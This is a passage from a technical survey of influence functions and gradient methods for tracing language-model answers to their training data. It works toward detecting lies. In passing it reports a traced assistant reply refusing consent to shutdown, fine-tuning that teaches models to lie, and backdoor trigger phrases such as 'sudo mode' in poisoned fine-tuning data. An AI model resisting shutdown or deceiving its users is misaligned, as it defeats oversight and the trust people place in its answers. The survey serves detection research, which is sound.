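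It is still unclear what the influence scores identified. The most influential examples differed from model to model. Influence correlated somewhat with how wrong and how assertive the advice was, but choosing examples by influence worked better than choosing them by those qualities. A developer could therefore use the scores to clean a dataset without understanding what makes the removed examples harmful.

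Part of the difficulty is that the loss on a whole answer reflects its topic and style as well as the trait of interest. The derivation allows any differentiable quantity in place of the answer's log-probability, including a measure of the trait computed from the model's hidden states. *Concept Influence* (2026) ranks fine-tuning data by their effect on traits such as sycophancy and "evil", and checks its rankings by retraining. The same approach could show which data encourage dishonesty, but it would first need a reliable internal measure of dishonesty, which a gradient detector is supposed to help provide.

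### Support, influence and knowledge

A document can state a fact, it can raise the probability of an answer, and a model can know the fact. Any of these can be true without the others.

Grosse and colleagues found that a document can state a fact but barely influence a model's answer about it. They asked a model to complete "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was" with the invented name Zorald Pfaff, and measured the influence of various made-up training sentences. Sentences that mentioned the presidency before the name had high influence scores. "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia" scored much lower, and removing the words about the presidency did not change its score, because its remaining influence came from the name alone.

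They suggest that a model handles words it has already read mostly in its lower layers and words it is about to predict mostly in its upper layers, so learning a fact in one order changes different weights from learning it in the other. This could also explain why a model can name the club where Oasis first played but fail to name the band when given the club. However, influence functions only estimate the effect of small changes near the final weights, and training as a whole may generalise better than those estimates indicate.

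A model also doesn't necessarily learn the facts stated in its training data. Akyürek and colleagues used a model that had already been trained on all of Wikipedia, but before fine-tuning, its top three answers included the right one for only 24.3% of their queries.

Training documents can also lead a model to give a correct answer that it doesn't know. The eight-billion-parameter model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but the most influential passage was about a different person, a political scientist in California named Alemayehu Mariam. Chang and colleagues think the model may guess in such cases from associations between names and nationalities. The correct answer is then based on much the same kind of evidence as a confabulation.

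A model can also infer a fact that no training document states. Akyürek and colleagues give the example of a model that learns from a sentence saying Barack Obama was born in Honolulu that he was born in Hawaii. A detector that searched only for explicit statements would wrongly flag that answer as unsupported.

Finally, training documents can contain false claims. Tracing a misconception would lead to the documents the model learned it from, so the misconception would look like well-supported knowledge.

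### Why a trace does not settle honesty

A trace shows only which documents made an answer likely. It can't show whether the answer is a lie, because that depends on what the model believes. If the Stone Roses answer traces to documents about Manchester bands, the model may have guessed, failed to recall Oasis, or lied.

Writing in "Oasis" as an alternative answer and tracing it would help a little. If a document that states the fact strongly influences that answer, this would suggest that the model had a chance to learn the fact, making a pure guess less likely. But it wouldn't show whether the model lied or failed to recall the fact. Asking the model the question neutrally would be a better way to tell, and would require no gradients or training data.

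The documents that most influence a deceptive answer might instead be about deception, but they would be hard to interpret. Grosse and colleagues traced a reply in which an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential documents included a science-fiction scene with the computer Hal and a story about a man close to death in a desert. They concluded that the model was probably imitating such material at an abstract level. They considered this only weak evidence against planning, since an ability to plan could draw on so many documents that none would stand out. It could be just as hard to tell whether a model copied a lie from fiction or planned it.

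The assistant that wrote this reply had also been fine-tuned, but the influence scores came from pretrained models. If fine-tuning teaches a model to lie, as it did in Cooney and colleagues' experiments, tracing its answers through the pretraining data would miss the cause.

None of these tracing studies compares lies with sincere errors. Researchers could run that comparison on an OLMo model, because its training data are public. They would use the model's neutral answers to sort its false answers into lies and sincere errors, then check whether the two groups trace to different kinds of documents. Both groups would need similarly worded prompts, because otherwise the traces might differ only because they lead to documents that resemble the prompts.

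## How far influence estimates can be trusted

The derivation of an influence score assumes that training reached a minimum of the loss and that removing one document would barely change the weights. Large neural networks seldom meet the first condition, so researchers have checked the estimates by experiment. In early experiments, they retrained image classifiers with one example left out. In later ones, they tested whether a language model's top-scoring training texts are related to the behaviour they are supposed to explain.

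### Comparing estimates with retraining

Koh and Liang found that their estimates agreed well with retraining, but the one deep network they tested had only 2,600 weights. Basu, Pope and Feizi tested larger networks in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020). They removed one training example, trained the network further from its existing weights, and recorded how the loss on a chosen test example changed. After repeating this for many training examples, they computed the rank correlation between the actual and estimated changes.

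Basu and colleagues started with Iris, a set of 150 flower measurements, because a network trained on it is small enough for them to invert the exact Hessian. The correlation between estimated and actual influence was 0.97 with weight decay, which penalises large weights, and 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which measures how sharply the loss curves, grew with depth. They think the first-order approximation behind the influence formula breaks down when the curvature is that high.

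The next table gives the rank correlations for larger image classifiers, from shallow to deep, on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). In each case the test image is the one with the highest loss.

| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, none | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 0.87 | 0.35 | not tested | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
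| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

With weight decay, the correlation falls as the networks get deeper. The effect of weight decay is less consistent, since three of the five networks on CIFAR-10 did better without it. Each correlation comes from one test image and 40 training images, a sample so small that chance alone can easily shift a rank correlation by 0.16. The gap between 0.22 and 0.26 is therefore too small to interpret, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 0.87 and 0.22.

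On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, the correlation was below 0.15 for both test images. But when Basu and colleagues trained the same model for two more epochs (passes through the data) without removing anything, the loss on one of the test images fell by 0.68. Removing a single image out of 1.2 million could hardly change the loss that much, so the correlation would have been low even if the estimates had been perfect.

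### Doubts about the test

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size and found no significant effect of depth or width. They blame the earlier trend on a lack of repetition and statistical testing.

Their version may have missed an effect of depth, though, because they computed gradients for only the last layer and retrained only that layer. With the earlier layers frozen, the last layer amounts to a logistic regression, whose loss is convex regardless of the network's depth. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they too found that the correlation dropped sharply in larger networks.

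They have two main objections to the test. The first is that retraining from the existing weights may not stay near the minimum where it began. On Iris the test loss settled smoothly during retraining, but on MNIST it fluctuated. The second is that rank correlation can be high even when the estimates are far off. It was 0.85 in one such case, the same as in a case where the estimates matched the true changes apart from their scale. This objection matters less for tracing an answer to documents, which usually requires only the order.

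Epifano and colleagues conclude that the low correlations are not evidence that influence functions give wrong explanations. That seems fair for large networks, but a faulty test can't show that the explanations are right either.

### A different quantity from retraining

Perhaps retraining was the wrong thing to compare with. Bae and others argued this in a 2022 paper called *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Revisiting Inverse Hessian Vector Products for Calculating Influence Functions*, set out the alternative, which is to minimise

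(1/N) Σᵢ D(h(xᵢ; θ), h(xᵢ; θ*)) + ε L_z(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ*‖²

Here θ* stands for the current weights, h(x; θ) for the scores that the model gives to each token, L_z for the loss on document z, and λ for the damping constant. D is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the model's outputs have moved from where they were. For the usual language-model loss it works out to

D = Σₖ p*ₖ log(p*ₖ / pₖ)

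where p* is the old set of token probabilities and p the new one. D is zero when the two are the same.

When ε is zero, the current weights minimise this objective, because D and the penalty on moving the weights are both zero there. It makes no difference whether training had finished. The derivation of influence then goes through as before and gives

dθ/dε = −(G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L_z

G is the Gauss–Newton Hessian, a version of the Hessian that cannot have negative curvature. Practical methods such as EK-FAC approximate this damped formula.

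The estimates therefore describe how the finished model's answer would change if the model were adjusted to make one document slightly more likely, while its other predictions and its weights stayed close to their current values. Leave-one-out retraining instead shows what the model would have become if it had been trained without that document.

Some of the low correlations that Basu and colleagues found therefore reflect a comparison with the wrong quantity rather than calculation errors. In the ImageNet experiment, the loss drifted because training was incomplete, and the new objective has no such drift. But a high score also means less under the new objective. A document with a high score can shift the finished model's answer, but the model might have learned to give the same answer without that document.

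Even against the new target, influence estimates agree unevenly. Klochkov and Liu compared estimates with the results of minimising the objective, using 25 training images and 500 test images from ImageNet. For some training images the two agreed closely, and for others both were too near zero to tell apart. For a third group both were large but disagreed, possibly because the minimisation had moved the weights too far for a quadratic approximation to hold.

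### Tests on fine-tuned language models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B with LoRA adapters on data with known groups of examples. One task mixed 20 harmful examples with harmless ones. In another, the examples fell into classes, such as five emotions or ten kinds of arithmetic problem. In the third, harmful examples contained trigger phrases such as "sudo mode". For each test case, a method succeeded if the training example it ranked highest belonged to the same group.

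The table shows how often the top-ranked example was right for three gradient methods and a baseline, RepSim. One gradient method leaves out the Hessian, and the other two, LiSSA and DataInf, approximate its inverse. RepSim compares the hidden states of the two texts.

| Task | Gradient methods, Llama 2 | RepSim, Llama 2 | Gradient methods, Mistral | RepSim, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, half of the data | 93–95% | 98% | 83–93% | 100% |
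| Harmful examples, 8% of the data | 0–7% | 98% | 10–21% | 96% |
| Emotions | 27–33% | 89% | 36–44% | 92% |
| Changes to a sentence's grammar | 14–39% | 100% | 32–54% | 100% |
| Arithmetic | 98–99% | 100% | 94–96% | 100% |
| One trigger phrase | 72–73% | 100% | 79–82% | 100% |
| Five trigger phrases | 26–43% | 100% | 16–20% | 96% |

RepSim scores highest in every row, though its lead shrinks further down the ranking. When harmful examples made up 8% of Mistral's data, they filled only 16% of RepSim's top 20 places, compared with 10% to 11% for the gradient methods and the 8% expected by chance.

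Belonging to the same group is also not the same as having influence. A sentence that expresses joy might help a model recognise sadness, because it shows what kind of answer to give. The assumption that group membership indicates influence is safest for the harmful examples. Fine-tuning on harmless data alone left the share of harmful requests that the models obeyed below 0.5%, while the mixture of harmful and harmless data raised it to about 90%, so the harmful examples clearly caused the change. For the class tasks, Li and colleagues fine-tuned new models on the examples that each method had picked. On emotions and grammar, RepSim's examples produced better models than those picked by the gradient methods, so the gradient methods missed useful data even if group membership is a poor measure of influence.

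### Damping and solver settings

Li and colleagues offer three explanations for the failure, and the most specific concerns damping. Along a direction where the loss has curvature μ, the damped inverse Hessian multiplies the gradient by 1/(μ + λ), which is 1/λ if the direction is flat. If nearly all directions are flat, the damped inverse is close to I/λ, which scales every direction equally, and the influence score reduces to a dot product of gradients. They prove that the error from approximating the inverse by I/λ is roughly ‖H‖/λ², where ‖H‖ is the size of the Hessian.

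That estimate holds only if the largest curvature is small compared with the damping. Klochkov and Liu used damping of 5, but measured a largest curvature of about 1,600 in the first Llama 7B and 5,600 in Mistral 7B. The damped inverse is 1/1,605 in a direction with a curvature of 1,600, over 300 times smaller than the 1/5 in a flat direction. Few directions have such high curvature, but gradients concentrate in them because G is built from the gradients of texts. The adapters that Li and colleagues trained may have much lower curvature than the full models, so damping could still explain their results.

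A badly tuned solver would have the same effect. LiSSA never inverts the Hessian. It looks for the vector u = (H + λI)⁻¹g by repeating a small step:

u ← u − η[(H + λI)u − g]

The first step from zero gives ηg, a constant multiple of the gradient. If the steps are too small or too few, u stays close to a multiple of the gradient, so the ranking stays close to that of plain gradient similarity. In most of the tests by Li and colleagues, LiSSA and the method without a Hessian scored within a point of each other. Either heavy damping or an unfinished calculation could explain this.

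Klochkov and Liu show how to choose the settings from G's largest eigenvalue, μmax, and its trace (the sum of its eigenvalues), both of which can be estimated without storing G. The step size η should be about 1/(μmax + λ), where λ is the damping, and the number of steps should be proportional to 1/(ηλ). For Mistral 7B with damping of 5, that means a step size of 0.0002, about 2,000 steps, and at least 200 tokens per step. With too little data per step, the calculation may not converge. In a test on an image classifier, batches a tenth of the recommended size converged more slowly even after averaging ten runs.

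They also tested what the inverse Hessian contributes when the solver does converge. They took ten facts, such as when Neil Armstrong walked on the Moon, wrote each in two ways, and compared the 20 sentences using OPT, a language model with 1.3 billion weights. Unrelated sentences generally looked more similar when compared by plain gradients than by influence, which includes the inverse Hessian. With the inverse Hessian, a sentence and its paraphrase consistently stood out from unrelated pairs. This is likely because high-curvature directions appear in the gradients of most texts and may represent general features such as sentence structure. With damping of 5, the inverse Hessian shrinks a component with curvature 1,600 to 0.3% of its size, relative to a flat direction, but leaves 91% of one with curvature 0.5. Rarer, more specific content then counts for more, much as keyword search gives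 more weight to rare words. The sample is small, but the experiment suggests that leaving out the Hessian makes it harder to tell related sentences from unrelated ones.

Li and colleagues give two other explanations, which are less specific. They found that the accuracy of gradient methods fluctuated during fine-tuning while RepSim's stayed steady, and they suspect that gradients become unreliable near convergence. They also argue that changes in the weights don't reflect changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning moved Llama 2's weights by a distance of 0.13 whether the data was harmless or harmful, but only the harmful data made the model obey harmful requests.

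But influence scores depend on whether the weights move in a direction that affects the answer, as well as on that distance. The harmless and harmful models ended up 0.18 apart, about the √2 × 0.13 expected if the two changes were at right angles. The difference in behaviour therefore did show up in the weights, as a difference in the direction of the change.

### Retraining on controlled data

Li and colleagues had to assume which examples ought to matter. Sindlinger and colleagues tested this by retraining, in four steps.

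1. They chose a property, either a point of grammar or a fact, and filtered out the training sentences that contained it.
2. They trained one GPT-2-type model on the full data and another, with the same starting weights, on the filtered data.
3. They kept the test questions that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong.
4. For each of these questions, they ranked training sentences by influence and counted how many of the top ten came from the filtered-out set.

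The models had about 125 million or 356 million weights and were trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. For each grammar question, a model had to choose between two sentences. The questions covered four points of grammar: pronouns that match their subject ("The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself"), quantifiers after "there" ("There are few cars", not "There are all cars"), the word order of questions ("Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?"), and words like "anymore" that normally need a negative. For facts, the model had to rank the right answer first in three different wordings.

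The study compared GradSim (plain gradient similarity), TrackStar without its optimiser-based rescaling, and K-FAC, which is EK-FAC without the correction to the measured curvatures. It ranked sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one. The table shows what share of the top ten sentences came from the filtered-out set, for the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens. The last two columns count the questions only the full model got right and the questions only the filtered model got right.

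| Point of grammar | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC | Only full model right | Only filtered model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% | 69 | 1 |
| Words that need a negative | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% | 33 | 1 |
| Word order in questions | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% | 191 | 49 |
| Reflexive pronouns | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% | 354 | 103 |

K-FAC did best on all four. Its finer settings hardly mattered in a smaller test, where the average stayed between 53% and 56% after changing the damping tenfold or adding the EK-FAC correction. On facts, TrackStar came first with K-FAC close behind, but the best results were only 35% on a general corpus and 26% on Wikipedia. That is still far above chance, because the sentences removed for all the facts together made up only 1.2% of the Wikipedia corpus.

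Keyword search found the right sentences every time for reflexive pronouns, where the two test sentences differ only in the pronoun. It tied with the best gradient method on word order and did worse on everything else. It did poorly on facts partly because subtracting "Paris is in Germany" from "Paris is in France" cancels the word "Paris", so any sentence about France scores well. Keyword search improved a lot when the researchers ranked by the correct sentence alone.

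The subtraction is also hard to use in practice, because it requires a right answer and a wrong one, and someone tracing a doubtful answer doesn't know whether that answer is right. Ranking by the correct sentence alone gave similar results for facts, word order and quantifiers, but it worked much less well for the other two points of grammar.

### Why influential examples often lack the target property

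Many sentences that seem to be misses are relevant in another way. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive pronoun, but it teaches a model that "boy" goes with masculine words. Sindlinger and colleagues found that most of the grammar examples from outside the filtered-out set offered partial evidence of this kind. For reflexive pronouns, the share of direct examples was much higher in models trained on less data, which suggests that the larger models relied more on related constructions.

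This indirect evidence seems to affect accuracy. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Dai and others that covered 15 points of grammar. In that study, removing the most influential sentences that did not contain the construction being tested lowered accuracy more than removing an equal number at random.

For facts, most of the influential sentences named only one of the two places or people. Another 4% to 9% stated the same relation for something else, such as the capital of Germany when the question was about France, and 2% to 13% contained a phrase like "capital of" with neither name. Such sentences can teach a model what type of answer fits or which answers are common, but not which answer is true.

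Even the direct hits often matched on a single word. Among the reflexive-pronoun sentences that K-FAC found for the largest model, 96% contained the same pronoun as the question. Among the sentences for words that need a negative, 79% contained the same word. A method that had identified the general rule should more often have returned sentences with other words that follow it.

Some of the misses probably come from the experiment rather than the influence estimates. If filtering only removed knowledge, the filtered model would almost never succeed where the full model failed. That was true for quantifiers, where K-FAC did best. On Wikipedia facts, the full model alone was right about 261 and the filtered model alone about 158. Filtering can explain some of those 158. With sentences about Warsaw gone, for example, the model may choose "Prague" over "Warsaw" as the capital of the Czech Republic.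 But chance differences between the two training runs must explain others. Chance will also have put some facts among the 261 that did not depend on the removed sentences, and no method could trace those correctly.

Results under stricter criteria fit this reading. When the researchers required the full model to strongly prefer the right answer and the filtered model to have almost no preference for it, influence scores separated learned from unlearned questions more clearly for three of the four points of grammar and for Wikipedia facts. The filters were also imperfect. The word-order filter caught about 62% of the relevant sentences in a hand-checked sample, so some apparent misses may have been correct.

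Each model was trained only once, and all were tiny by current standards, so larger models may behave differently. Sindlinger and colleagues cite work by Grosse and colleagues and by Ruis and colleagues (2025) as a sign that influence functions pick up more abstract connections as models grow. But for facts, results from larger models are not much more encouraging. When Ruis and colleagues used EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion weights, documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases.

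### Which failures carry over to gradient detectors

A detector that uses only the gradient of an answer avoids many of these problems. It needs no inverse Hessian, so neither damping nor an unfinished solver can distort it. The gradient can be computed whether or not training has reached a minimum, though the detector's theory may still assume a minimum, as the theorem behind EPGS does. The detector makes no prediction about retraining, so noise in retraining doesn't affect it.

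Some of the findings above concern the gradient itself, which can be a poor guide even when it is exact. If unrelated sentences have similar gradients because they share common features of language, a detector that compares raw gradients by angle, as Grad Detect does, will partly measure those features. The direct hits that Sindlinger and colleagues found are further evidence that gradients respond strongly to particular words. RepSim's success is another reason to compare every gradient detector with one that uses hidden states.

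Sensitivity to small changes in the input carries over most directly. In the influence formula, only the query gradient depends on the test input, so any change in the scores has to come through it. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, work out the effect in an appendix for a single unit with input x, weights w and loss g(w · x). The gradient with respect to the weights is

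J = g′(w · x) x

If the input changes by a small amount δ, the gradient changes by

ΔJ ≈ g″(w · x)(w · δ) x + g′(w · x) δ

The first term changes every entry of the gradient by the same proportion, (w · δ) g″/g′. The appendix omits the second term, which is small when δ is small compared with x.

This proportion can become large when there are many inputs. Suppose w has length 1 and gives n inputs equal weights, so each weight is 1/√n. Shifting every input by 0.01 in the most damaging direction makes w · δ equal to 0.01 × √n, which is 0.1 for 100 inputs and 1 for 10,000. If the shifts have random signs, they mostly cancel, and w · δ is typically about 0.01 however many inputs there are.

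In this simple model, the first term points along x, as the gradient does. It changes the gradient's length but not its direction, so it would multiply all the influence scores by the same factor and leave their order unchanged. But the full change in length would affect a detector based on the gradient norm. If the loss is the negative logarithm of a probability π given by a sigmoid function, g″/g′ equals −π. Raising w · x by 0.1 when π is 0.9 then shortens the gradient by about 9%, because the model becomes more confident.

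In a deep network, the direction can also change. Ghorbani and colleagues trained the last layer of an image classifier to tell roses from sunflowers, then altered 200 test images too slightly for a person to notice. The predicted flower stayed the same, but on average only two of the five most influential training images were still in the top five, and the influence scores before and after were essentially uncorrelated. For one sunflower, the most influential images changed from sunflowers to pink and red roses. Random changes of about the same size affected the scores much less, with an average rank correlation of 0.8. These numbers may overstate how sensitive the gradient is, because the inverse Hessian can magnify small changes in flat directions.

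Nobody can alter a written question by 0.01, so the nearest equivalents are paraphrases, added filler words, or noise in the embeddings, which EPGS uses as a signal. A researcher could test a detector by asking the Boardwalk question in ten different ways and scoring the answer "the Stone Roses" each time. If the scores vary as much between wordings as they do between true and false answers, no fixed threshold will work. The result for random changes suggests that ordinary rewording might be tolerable, but the result for deliberate changes is more worrying where someone has a reason to defeat the detector.

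Some variation between wordings is correct, though. Ghorbani and colleagues stress that the explanations for two versions of an input can differ and both be right, because the network behaves differently around each version. A model may recall Oasis under one wording but not another, and its gradient should then differ too. A cleaner test of a detector's stability therefore uses questions that the model answers the same way, with about the same confidence, under every wording.
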